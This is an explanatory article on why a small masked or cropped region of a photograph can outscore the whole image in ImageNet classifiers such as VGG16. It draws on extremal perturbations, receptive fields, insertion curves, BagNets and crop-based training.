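# Why a small part of an image can score higher than the whole image in an image classifier

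## Class scores, masks and crops

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a number, or score, for each category in a fixed list, such as "porcupine" or "mousetrap". The category with the highest score is its answer. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that are adjusted during training on labelled photographs. To find out which part of a photograph led to an answer, researchers often hide some of the pixels and run the network again. Sometimes the score for the right category rises above its value for the complete photograph, even though most of the picture is hidden and one would expect the score to fall.

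In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) searched a photograph labelled "porcupine" for the regions that best preserved the "porcupine" score from the network VGG16, and blurred everything else. With about 15% of the image left sharp, the "porcupine" score was higher than for the original photograph. That is about the area of a square 87 pixels wide in VGG16's input of 224 by 224 pixels.

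This is odd because blurring seems able to remove evidence of a porcupine but not to add any. Fong and colleagues wrote the expectation down as a hypothesis. Let $x$ be the image, $m_a$ the best mask that keeps a fraction $a$ of it, and $\Phi$ the score. Then

$$a_1 \le a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(m_{a_1}\otimes x) \le \Phi(m_{a_2}\otimes x),$$

where $m \otimes x$ is the image after masking. Keeping the whole image amounts to a mask with an area of 100%, so the inequality, taken all the way up, would forbid any part from outscoring the photograph. They found that it held for 98.45% of the test images, but only over a limited range. For each image the check covered areas below the smallest one that reached the full-image score, meaning the score on the unaltered image. The porcupine's 15% lies outside that range.

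### ImageNet and its single label

The porcupine photograph and the category list both come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the internet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition from which the version in general use comes. That version has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, and researchers usually test on the validation images. No class contains another. For example, there are classes for 120 breeds of dog, but no general class "dog".

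Each image has exactly one label. To assign it, the organisers entered the class name into image search engines and then asked crowd workers whether each result contained an object of that class. They encouraged the workers to accept images regardless of clutter, partial occlusion or the number of objects. A porcupine label therefore means only that there is a porcupine somewhere in the image, and it may not be the main subject. In the average class the object fills 35.8% of the image area, and in the 537 classes with the smallest objects the average is 24.1%. The sharp region in the porcupine case covered a smaller share of the image than either average.

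One label is often not enough for an ImageNet image. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) shows a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole validation set and found that 33.3% of the images need more than one label. Earlier estimates ranged from 11.0% to 21.6%. The new figure is higher partly because the annotators first marked every object they could find and then chose those that stand out at first viewing.

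They also judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class at all. The organisers' own check found a much lower rate, with 5 errors in 1,500 test images. Some of the gap probably comes from lookalike species. One "Saharan horned viper" was actually a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to a non-expert, so a crowd worker would be unlikely to notice the mistake. The new annotators are not wildlife experts either, and their second pass is still under way, so the 12% may change slightly. The share of multi-label images matters more for masking experiments, because in about a third of the validation photographs, a mask that keeps the labelled object may also hide something that belongs to another class.

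### From pixels to class scores

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the family of networks that includes VGG16. Most of VGG16's layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter, here 3 by 3, across its input and computes a weighted sum of the numbers under the filter at each position. The network then sets negative results to zero. Each filter produces a map of where a pattern occurs. Early filters detect edges and colours, and later ones detect combinations of what the earlier layers found.

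VGG16 shrinks its maps five times by keeping only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, which reduces their width from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. The result is the feature grid, which has 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds 512 numbers and corresponds to a 32-pixel step across the photograph.

The last part of the network turns this grid into one number per class. VGG16 feeds all 25,088 values into three fully connected layers, in which every output draws on every input with its own weight, and the third layer has 1,000 outputs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) proposed ResNet, which also produces a 7-by-7 grid but averages it over its 49 positions before applying a single fully connected layer. *Network In Network* (2013) had proposed this averaging, called global average pooling, as a replacement for the older stack of fully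 connected layers.

The 1,000 outputs are the class scores, or logits. They can be any size and either sign. A last step, softmax, converts them into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. If $s_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{s_k}}.$$

The softmax denominator includes every class, so the probability of "porcupine" can change even when its own score doesn't. In a made-up example, "porcupine" scores 8, "beaver" scores 7 and all other classes are negligible, so softmax gives "porcupine" a probability of 73%. If a mask lowers "porcupine" to 7.5 and "beaver" to 4, the probability of "porcupine" rises to 97% although its score has dropped. Probabilities alone can't distinguish this from a real increase in the score. Fong and colleagues measured the score before softmax, so this effect doesn't explain their porcupine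 result.

Adding the same amount to all 1,000 class scores doesn't change the probabilities, and the standard training objective is computed from the probabilities. Training therefore constrains the differences between scores much more than their absolute values. This makes raw scores from two different networks mostly not comparable, though it still makes sense to compare one network's "porcupine" score on two versions of the same photograph.

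### How much of the image one grid position covers

It is tempting to think of each grid position as a small tile of the photograph. The tile is in fact very large. The receptive field of a position is the region of the input that can affect its value, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

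Here $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. A filter of width 3 adds two positions to the receptive field, and each position spans more pixels every time an earlier layer shrinks the maps. In VGG16, the five blocks of layers add 5, 10, 28, 56 and 112 pixels to the initial 1, for a total of 212.

The central position of the grid can use information from a 212-pixel square, about 90% of the input. The receptive field of a corner position extends 122 pixels into the input, and the rest lies beyond the edge, where the network fills in zeros. In the 50-layer ResNet, the field is 483 pixels wide, enough for every position to cover the entire input.

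Pixels near the centre of the receptive field influence the output more because they have more paths through the network to it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the effective receptive field, the part with real influence, takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. The value at a grid position over the porcupine's head therefore depends mostly on the head, but blurring the far side of the photograph can still change that value. A mask can thus affect grid positions outside the area it covers.

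*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presents the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide. The network computes the class scores from one extra "classification token" that collects information from the patches. Any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on, so the network has no receptive field that grows with depth.

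### Masking and cropping

There are several ways to give a network only part of a photograph, and papers do not always distinguish between them. Suppose the part of interest is a 96-by-96-pixel square, about 18% of a 224-by-224 input.

| Operation | What surrounds the part | Size of the part, in pixels | Feature grid in a ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking in place | fill | 96 × 96 | 7 × 7 |
| Cropping without enlargement | nothing | 96 × 96 | 3 × 3 |
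| Cropping with enlargement | nothing | 224 × 224 | 7 × 7 |

Masking in place leaves the part where it was and at its old size, and changes only the surroundings. The mask $m$ assigns each pixel $u$ a value of 1 (keep) or 0 (replace), and the kept pixels are the retained region, which can have any shape. With a fill $f$ for the replaced pixels, the network receives

$$\hat{x}(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,f(u).$$

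The masked pixels must be filled with something, because the network takes a number at every pixel. No fill is neutral, so the score for a masked image always reflects both the retained region and the fill. Fong and colleagues used a strong Gaussian blur, which removes detail but leaves the broad colours of the scene. They mention fading to black as another option, which also removes the colours but adds a large dark area to the input.

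Cropping without enlargement cuts out a rectangle and feeds it to the network at its original size. As with masking, the object keeps its size in pixels and loses its surroundings, but no fill replaces them. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that convolutions at the borders of the crop take in zeros where, in the full photograph, they would take in neighbouring pixels. The feature grid also shrinks. A ResNet can still process the crop because it can average over 9 positions as easily as over 49, but the standard VGG16 cannot because its first fully connected layer requires a 7 by 7 grid. The usual solution is to paste the crop onto a plain canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, which is again masking, with a rectangular mask and a constant fill.

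Cropping with enlargement, which is what most people mean by a crop, stretches the rectangle to the full input size. This changes both the surroundings and the object's size. The 96-pixel square becomes 2.3 times as wide and covers 5.4 times the area. A rectangle that is not square is also distorted unless the experimenter allows for it. If the crop comes from the original file, which may be much larger than 224 pixels, it can also keep fine detail that the full photograph lost when it was scaled down. Any of these changes could contribute to a higher score on an enlarged crop.

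Training can include enlarged parts of images. Simonyan and Zisserman trained some of their networks on 224-pixel crops from photographs whose shorter side they had scaled to between 256 and 512 pixels. When the shorter side is 512 pixels, a crop covers at most 19% of the picture. It may show a small object or only part of one, but it keeps the label of the whole image.

On average, though, cropping lowers accuracy. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each validation image to its largest annotated object, the share of correct answers fell by 5.6 to 11 percentage points in all eight models they compared, including current ones. Accuracy is a coarser measure than a class score, so the scores of many individual images could still rise even as average accuracy falls. But the drop does suggest that cropping tightly around the object does not generally improve the answer, and that a region like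 the porcupine's 15% has to be searched for.

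## How a small region is found and compared with the whole image

VGG16's input has 50,176 pixels, and a mask can keep or replace each of them, so there are too many masks to try them all. Researchers therefore use an optimiser. It starts from a mask, calculates how a small change to the mask at each pixel would affect the class score, adjusts the mask to raise the score, and repeats this many times. The resulting region depends on what the optimiser maximises and which masks are allowed.

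In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi put three aims into one formula. They looked for the mask that maximises

$$\Phi(m\otimes x) - \lambda\|m\|_1 - \beta\,\mathcal{S}(m).$$

Here $\|m\|_1$, the sum of the mask's values, measures the kept area, and $\mathcal{S}(m)$ is larger for masks with irregular shapes. The researcher has to choose $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and different choices give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Fong and colleagues pointed out two years later that the meaning of this trade-off is unclear, because a class score, an area and a degree of smoothness have no common unit. The search also determines the area, so the researcher can't simply ask for the best 10% of a photograph.

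Their 2019 method sets the area in advance and maximises the score alone:

$$m_a = \underset{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1=a|\Omega|}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \Phi(m\otimes x).$$

$|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels in the image, $a$ is the fraction to keep, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. With $a$ at 5%, the optimiser has about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide, and looks for the placement that gives the image's labelled class the highest score. A reverse search looks for the region whose blurring lowers the score most. Fong and colleagues call the reverse search "deletion" and the search for a region to keep "preservation". Their ImageNet masks come from preservation unless they note otherwise.

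### Fixing the area and the shape

Gradients can't be used to adjust a mask whose pixels can only be 0 or 1, so during the search the mask may take any value in between. A mask with the value 0.2 everywhere can then count as 20% of the image area without selecting a region. It only makes the whole image a little less blurred.

Fong and colleagues close the loophole by sorting. They put all the mask's values in ascending order and compare them with a target list $r_a$, in which the first $(1-a)|\Omega|$ entries are 0 and the rest are 1. The penalty is the squared distance between the two lists:

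$$R_a(m) = \|\mathrm{vecsort}(m) - r_a\|^2.$$

For an image of ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros and two ones. A mask whose sorted values are seven zeros, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 has a penalty of 0.13. A mask of 0.2 at every pixel has the right total but a penalty of 1.6. A low penalty therefore requires both the right area and a value fairly close to 0 or 1 at each pixel. Sorting discards the positions of the values, so the penalty doesn't affect where the region goes.

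The optimiser then maximises $\Phi(m\otimes x) - \lambda R_a(m)$. This brings back a weight $\lambda$, but it doesn't need careful balancing, because Fong and colleagues make it as large as numerical stability allows so that the mask's area almost exactly matches the target. They start it at 300 and double it twice during the 1,600 steps of each search.

The shape needs a restriction too. Without one, the optimiser could scatter the kept pixels in a fine pattern that raises the score without showing any recognisable part of the object. Fong and colleagues therefore optimise a smaller, coarser mask $\bar m$ and compute the full-size mask from it by what they call max-convolution:

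$$m(u) = \max_{v}\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

The kernel $k$ is a small disc, flat in the middle and fading towards its edge. Taking the maximum leaves a single 1 among zeros at 1 and adds a soft edge around it. Ordinary smoothing would average neighbouring values and reduce that 1 to a faint smear, so the network would never receive that spot sharply. Fong and colleagues also prove that the finished mask can't change more steeply from pixel to pixel than the kernel does. In practice they use a softened maximum, because an exact one passes a gradient to very few values at a time.

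A "5%" mask doesn't keep exactly 5% of the image, because its edges are soft. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi note in *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"* that a slight mismatch with the target list remains at the end of the search. The mask's value at each pixel sets how strongly that pixel is blurred, so the region has a fringe of partly blurred pixels. The fringe matters little at 40%, but at 5% it is long compared with the area it surrounds.

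### The porcupine curve

Fong and colleagues run a separate search for each of six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. Every search starts from a mask that keeps everything, so the 10% region need not contain the 5% region. They then choose the smallest area whose region reaches a threshold $\Phi_0$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a\otimes x)\ge\Phi_0\}.$$

In the image experiments, the threshold is the full-image score. The mask at $a^*$ is the extremal perturbation, and in theory no smaller mask from the smooth family can reach the threshold. In practice, only six areas are available, and the optimiser can miss the best mask. A photograph with a chosen area of 20% may well contain a 12% region that also reaches the threshold, so it is safer to read the chosen area as an upper limit on the smallest area needed.

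For the porcupine, Fong and colleagues plot the class score against the area on an axis that runs from 0 to 35. The kept region outscores the full image at 15%, which isn't one of the six areas measured, so that value probably comes from the line between the measurements at 10% and 20%. The supplement shows two porcupine photographs, both with a chosen area of 20%, which is what the rule would give for a curve that crosses the threshold between those two points. The paper doesn't give a number for how much higher the region scores.

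A second curve in the same plot shows the score with the mask reversed, so that the region is blurry and the rest is sharp. When the region covers about 20% of the image, this score is close to that of a completely blurred photograph, so the other 80% adds almost nothing to the "porcupine" score on its own. Yet the full photograph scores lower than the 15% region. If the score were a simple sum of contributions from different places, revealing the surroundings should leave it roughly unchanged. Perhaps the surroundings lower the score mainly in combination with the porcupine, but two curves from one photograph are weak evidence for that.

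For some photographs, an even smaller region is enough. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes masks that keep 5, 10 and 20% of a mousetrap photograph, and reports that the network still predicts "mousetrap" with high confidence. The supplement lists a mousetrap with a chosen area of 5%, so that region scored at least as high as the full image. It also shows a green lizard at 20%, a region that must have reached the full-image score too, but it doesn't give the region's score.

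### How many images have such a region

The supplement shows the chosen masks for the first 60 images of the ImageNet validation set, so the images weren't selected for striking results. The figure has 58 area labels. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs of areas in the sweep that are smaller than the chosen area.

| Chosen area | Images | Pairs of smaller areas |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 0 |
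| 10% | 17 | 0 |
| 20% | 27 | 1 |
| 40% | 9 | 3 |
| 60% | 1 | 6 |
| 80% | 1 | 10 |

Twenty of the 58 images (34%) reach the full-image score with 10% of the picture or less, and 47 (81%) with 20% or less. The three that need only 5% are the mousetrap, a tailed frog and a sturgeon. At the high end, a brain coral needs 60% and a vulture 80%, though a second vulture needs only 20%.

The rule only guarantees that these regions score at least as high as the full image. But exact ties between class scores are very rare, so in nearly all 58 images the region must score higher, even if only slightly. A region that outscores the whole image is therefore the normal case for VGG16 with a blurred background.

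The comparison favours the mask, which makes its higher score less surprising. At each area, the optimiser has 1,600 steps to find a mask with a high score, while the full image is not optimised. Even if hiding pixels raised and lowered the score more or less at random, a search through so many masks would find some that score higher than the full image. A higher score alone is therefore weak evidence. A large difference would be more informative, and so would a higher score found without any search.

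Unfortunately the supplement hides the large ones. For the first 50 validation images it draws a bar at each area, with the height

$$v = \min\left(\frac{\Phi(m_a\otimes x)-\Phi_{\min}}{\Phi_0-\Phi_{\min}},\ 1.25\right),$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the score of the completely blurred image. (The printed formula has a maximum instead of a minimum, which must be a slip, since the text says the bars stop growing at 25% above the full-image score.) A bar of height 1 stands for the full-image score. The 25% refers to the gap between the blurred and the full image. Suppose the blurred image scores 4 and the full image 20. The bars then stop at 24, and a region that scores 25 looks the same as one that scores 35.

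### Why the score can fall as the area grows

The best 20% of a picture can outscore the best 80% because the area condition requires the mask to keep exactly the fraction $a$. The larger mask has room for everything in the smaller one, but when the helpful pixels run out, it has to include harmful ones.

As an example, let an image consist of four equal tiles that add 5, 4, −1 and −2 to the class score.

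| Area | Best score with exactly this area | Best score with at most this area |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 9 | 9 |
| 75% | 8 | 9 |
| 100% | 6 | 9 |

If the mask must keep an exact share of the image, the score peaks at 50% and then falls to 6, the full-image score. The curve always ends at the full-image score because the only mask allowed at 100% is the one that keeps everything. If the mask may keep at most a given share, the best score can't fall as the limit rises, because every mask allowed at 50% is still allowed at 75%. Real networks don't add up tiles like this, but the same reasoning applies to them because it depends only on the set of allowed masks growing.

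A poor search can also distort the curve, but only by underestimating the best score at a given area. For example, if the optimiser gets stuck when the mask covers 60% of the image, the measured score there will be too low. A poor search can't create a false excess, because a single mask that scores above the full image is enough to show that an excess exists.

Some newer search methods assume that the score doesn't fall as regions are added. *Less is More* (2024) divides the image into sub-regions and greedily selects a small set of them, adding the most useful one at each step. It proves that its objective never decreases as the set grows, assuming that each added region contributes to the explanation. If the objective were the class score, the tiles worth −1 and −2 would break that assumption. A later paper with the same main title, *Less is More* (2025), evaluates a set of regions by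 combining four criteria, one of which favours regions that differ from those already in the set. The set that does best on the combined criteria need not have the highest class score, so this kind of search isn't a good way to find the largest excess.

### What the 98.45% result covers

Larger regions scored at least as high as smaller ones in 98.45% of the 50,000 validation images, leaving about 775 exceptions. The test stops before $a^*$, so it can't detect a drop in score after the peak.

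In the sweep of six areas, an image passes automatically if its chosen area is 5% or 10%, because the sweep then includes at most one smaller area and a comparison needs two. This applies to 20 of the 58 images in the table. Another 27 need to pass only one comparison, between 5% and 10%.

If the table is typical of the whole validation set and the test used the same six areas, all the exceptions would come from about two thirds of the images, and the failure rate among those would be 2.4% instead of 1.55%. That is still low, so the test supports the claim that the score usually climbs steadily until it reaches the full-image score. But if the comparison included the full image, every image with an excess at its chosen area would fail, which is probably nearly all of the 58.

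### Insertion curves

One way to plot a score against area with less computation is to rank all the pixels once and reveal them in that order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed this in *RISE* (2018) as a test for saliency maps, which are heatmaps that rate the importance of each pixel to the network's answer. The insertion test adds pixels in order of importance and records the class probability as it rises. The deletion test removes them from the full image in the same order. *RISE* illustrates deletion with a photograph of a goldfish, where a steep drop in the "goldfish" probability counts as a sign of a good saliency map. This example shows how fast the probability falls and doesn't document a small region that outscores the whole image.

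To compare saliency maps, researchers reduce each curve to one number. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the insertion score as

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_c(x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is the image after the $s$ most important pixels have appeared on a blank background, and $p_c$ is the probability of the class. A complete insertion curve ends at the full image, so any point above its end is an excess, at least in probability. The average conceals this. A curve that overshoots at 10% can have the same insertion score as one that simply rises earlier.

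Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) give probabilities for two individual regions in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*. They used VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16, and blurred the rest of each image. With 2.3% of the pixels sharp, VGG19 gave the label "Pomeranian" a probability of 82.9%, compared with 100% for the full photograph. With 3.1% sharp in another image, it gave "trailer truck" 86.2%, compared with 99.7% for the full photograph.

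Neither region has a higher probability than the full image, but neither was likely to. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the Pomeranian's region could at best have tied. The method, I-GOS, also searches for the pixels whose removal lowers the score most, which aren't necessarily the pixels that score highest alone. We can't tell from the probabilities whether the truck's class score rose or fell. The odds of "trailer truck" against all other classes together fell from about 330 to 1 to about 6 to 1, but this could be entirely due to higher scores for the other classes.

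Qi and colleagues also report that some insertion curves fall and later rise again. They attribute this to newly revealed parts that contain features of other classes, which raise those classes' scores and so lower the probability of the correct class. In these cases a smaller set of pixels gives a higher probability than a larger set that contains it, but not necessarily a higher one than the full image gives. They also show a failure in which the curve hardly changes until almost every pixel has been restored. In their experience, the method usually works badly when the network is wrong or gives the class a probability below 1%.

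The insertion score also depends on the size of the pieces. On 5,000 validation images, the average for I-GOS with VGG19 was 0.52 when the heatmap had a separate value for each pixel, and 0.64 when it had one value for each square of a 14-by-14 grid. Qi and colleagues explain that larger pieces contain more complete context. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds a similar effect of grid size and prefers the deletion test, because insertion starts from an arbitrary background (pure black in that paper) that is far from the original image. This is a problem for regions that cover a few percent of the image, because they appear at the start of the curve, where nearly all of the input is still background.

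### The smallest sufficient region

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own. In their example, a photograph of several seals, the region contains part of one seal's face, with whiskers. The network classifies this region as a seal with over 90% confidence, although they think even a human would find it hard to recognise.

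A sufficient region must reach a confidence threshold that doesn't depend on the image, whereas an extremal perturbation must match the full image's score. A sufficient region can therefore score well below the full image. If the network is unsure about the full image, a region can also match its score without being sufficient. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) instead defines a region as $\delta$-confident if its confidence is at least $\delta$ times that of the full image. It uses the term "adjustment pixels" for pixels that are in neither the sufficient nor the necessary part but are needed to adjust the confidence. When a region scores higher than the full image, some pixels outside the region must lower the confidence.

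Dabkowski and Gal worried that a mask could raise the score through artefacts of its own, so they evaluate regions by cropping. They take the tightest rectangle around the region, stretch it to the network's input size, and compute

$$s(a,p) = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p,$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability of the class. Lower values are better, so the measure favours small crops that the network still classifies with confidence.

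Two rectangles that involve no search, the whole image and a centred box with half its area, served as comparisons. With the 2014 network GoogLeNet, the average $s$ on ImageNet was 1.366 for the whole image and 0.645 for the centre box. Most of that difference comes from the reward for a smaller area. Without it, the average of $-\log p$ is 1.366 for the whole image and about 1.338 for the centre box, so the geometric mean of the right class's probability was slightly higher for the box, at about 26.2% compared with 25.5%.

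That gain is tiny, and the box covers half the image, which is much more than a few percent. But the box was in the same place in every photograph, so no optimiser could have fitted it to the network. Dabkowski and Gal note that many ImageNet images have a large, dominant object in the centre. A box of this size would often keep that object while removing some of the surroundings. The crop also made everything in it about 1.4 times as wide and tall, so this comparison can't separate the effect of removing the surroundings from that of enlarging the object.

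## Why a small part of an object carries most of the evidence

A network can label a photograph "porcupine" without using the whole porcupine. It only has to score that class above the other 999, and a patch of quills may be enough. Training pushes it in this direction. The usual training objective for a classifier is the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is

$$L = -\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the labelled class. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss. The upward pressure on the score of the labelled class is

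$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = 1 - p_c.$$

If the quills alone raise the probability of "porcupine" to 99%, the loss is 0.01. The pressure to raise the score further is also 0.01, a fiftieth of what it would be at 50%. Learning the snout and the feet could reduce the loss by at most another 0.01, so this photograph does little to teach the network about them. Photographs in which the quills are out of view do more to teach it about the snout. The network therefore probably learns to respond to several parts of the animal but needs only one or two of them in any given photograph.

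This argument applies to probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. A class score has no upper limit, so more parts of the animal can still raise it even when they no longer affect the answer.

### The parts that masks keep

When the mask can keep only 5% of the image, the highest-scoring region for VGG16 is the fret board in a photograph of a banjo and a tusk in a photograph of an elephant. At 20%, the regions cover more of the object. Fong and colleagues conclude from such examples that the foreground object alone (an ostrich) or a distinctive part (a dog's nose) is usually sufficient. They don't report how often this holds, but the areas chosen for most images in their supplement are small, which is consistent with their conclusion.

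These parts may not be what sets the class apart. ImageNet also has classes for acoustic and electric guitars, which have fret boards too. The search maximises only the "banjo" score, so it can select a part that raises all three scores. The mask shows which part is responsible for the "banjo" score in VGG16. One would have to check the guitar scores as well to find out whether that part separates banjos from guitars.

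When an image contains several objects of the same class, their contributions to the score add up. In photographs of impalas and of spiders, Fong and colleagues found that the score kept rising as the mask grew to take in more of the animals. A second impala has the same horns and markings as the first, so it can raise the score in the same way, even though the label doesn't depend on how many impalas there are. In a photograph of a herd, a single animal is therefore less likely to match the score of the full image.

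In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how often a small region is enough across the whole validation set. They divided each image into 49 squares and searched for small combinations that kept at least 90% of the class probability a VGG network gave the full image. For 80% of the images, 10 squares or fewer, about a fifth of the area, were enough. When they chose the squares with heatmaps from I-GOS or from Grad-CAM, another saliency method, 10 squares were enough for only about half of the images. So a weaker search can make the evidence look more spread out than it is.

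Some images have more than one such region. In one photograph of a goldfinch, each of three different regions was enough for the classifier to label it "goldfinch" with high confidence. How common this is is uncertain, because two of the paper's tables disagree. With the widest search, one table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image. In the other table, 79% of images have only one and 15% have two, which implies an average closer to 1.2.

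### Classifying from small patches alone

A mask experiment tests a network that could use the whole photograph during training. Brendel and Bethge (2019) instead built networks that can't combine distant parts of an image (*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*). These BagNets are ResNet-50s in which 1-by-1 filters replace most of the 3-by-3 filters. A 1-by-1 filter doesn't enlarge the receptive field, so each position in the final feature grid depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

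At each position in an image, a BagNet computes 2,048 features and applies a linear classifier to them to get a local score for each class. It averages the local scores over all positions to get the image's class scores, so where a feature occurs makes no difference. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, five unconnected wheels contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

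| Patch width | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Top-5 accuracy | Correlation with VGG16's class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% | 0.88 |

A BagNet with 17-pixel patches matches the top-5 accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes. The smallest BagNet, with 9-pixel patches, still has a correlation of 0.70 with VGG16.

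The patches with the highest local scores often show recognisable parts, such as a flamingo's beak or the text on a book jacket. Good evidence for a class can also come from something that isn't part of the object. For "tench", a large fish, the top patches often show fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

BagNets show that local evidence is enough to classify ImageNet images, but not that evidence from a single place is enough. A BagNet uses every patch, and its correct answer may rest on hundreds of weak local scores. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each local score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original at some thresholds. The number of positions with some evidence therefore seems to matter more than how strong the evidence is at any one of them.

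The best evidence that ordinary networks work in a similar way comes from VGG16. A high correlation between its class scores and a BagNet's is only weak evidence, since both networks learned from the same labels. But when Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that kept local patterns and destroyed the overall arrangement, VGG16's accuracy only fell from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked image patches separately and then together. When the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, the separate effects on VGG16 roughly added up to the joint effect, as they would in a BagNet.

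Deeper networks resemble BagNets less. Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 tiles (8 by 8 pixels each) that BagNet-17 rated most important, which cover about 13% of the image. The average probability of the leading class dropped to 15% in VGG16, 26% in ResNet-50 and 37% in the 152-layer ResNet. So in VGG16, the remaining 87% of the image often isn't enough to make up for losing a few small parts. The deeper networks recover more from the rest of the image, and distant parts interact more strongly in them.

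### The smallest patch that is enough

In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) trained networks to classify images from a single patch, to find out how much of an object a classifier needs. They used images of 32 by 32 pixels in which a single object usually fills the frame, so a patch covers roughly the same share of the object as of the image. There were ten classes, with 25,000 training images and 5,000 test images.

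Their model cuts the image into overlapping square patches, enlarges each to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it to a small convolutional network. For each class, it then takes the highest score from any patch, and softmax turns these ten maxima into probabilities:

$$S^c = \max_p S^c_p.$$

The model must learn to locate the useful patch from the image labels alone. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum trained a separate model for each of 16 patch widths, from 32 pixels down to 2. The minimal recognizable patch is the highest-scoring patch at the smallest width that still gives the correct class.

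With patches 12 pixels wide, which cover 14% of the image area, every class reached at least 50% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Cars did well at all patch sizes, probably because photographers tend to take them from similar angles and because a wheel is a clear sign of a car. A very small patch of foliage can identify a tree. Birds and cats needed larger patches that show more of their structure.

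The choice of classes affected these sizes. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum first tried CIFAR-10, which has both cars and trucks, but the model often favoured one class of a similar pair over the other because a part such as a wheel fits both. They therefore assembled a set with fewer similar classes. ImageNet has many similar dog breeds, so a patch that is enough to tell a dog from a frog may not help tell one breed from another. People also could not recognise most of the minimal patches, which Fonaryov and Lindenbaum attribute to the small number of classes.

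Confidence usually fell abruptly as the patches shrank. For 3,492 of the 5,000 test images, the probability of the correct class dropped by more than 0.5 between two neighbouring widths. The largest drop averaged 0.62, and in 3,418 images this drop came exactly where the answer changed from right to wrong. The smaller patch seems to have lost a detail the classifier needed.

Part of the drop has less dramatic explanations. Going from a width of 12 pixels to 10 removes 31% of the patch's area. Each width also has a separately trained model, so the drop includes any difference between the two models. And softmax probabilities change quickly when the top two scores are close. If the correct class goes from 1.5 points ahead of its only rival to 1.5 points behind, its probability falls from 82% to 18%, although its own score may have changed by 3 points or less. The drops are therefore better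 evidence that recognition can depend on a small detail than that the class score collapses.

### Learning from crops

The standard way to train on ImageNet makes a classifier more likely to use parts of objects. Each time a photograph comes up in training, random resized cropping cuts a random rectangle from it, resizes the rectangle to 224 by 224 pixels and keeps the label of the whole photograph. In the widely used PyTorch software, the rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph by default, so about 13% of crops cover less than a fifth of it. Over 90 passes through the training set, a common length, each photograph appears in about 12 such crops.

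If a training crop shows only an elephant's tusk, the network must learn to predict "elephant" from the tusk. If the crop shows only grass, the "elephant" label is wrong, and training pushes the network to associate grass with elephants. The network therefore regularly trains on inputs that resemble a retained region, except that a crop is enlarged and has no fill around it.

Not every network learned from crops this small. The table gives the smallest share of a square photograph that a training crop could cover.

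| Network | How the training crops were made | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fixed scale | 224-pixel crop after scaling to 256 pixels | 77% |
| VGG16, varying scale | 224-pixel crop after scaling to 256–512 pixels | 19% |
| ResNet, original recipe | 224-pixel crop after scaling to 256–480 pixels | 22% |
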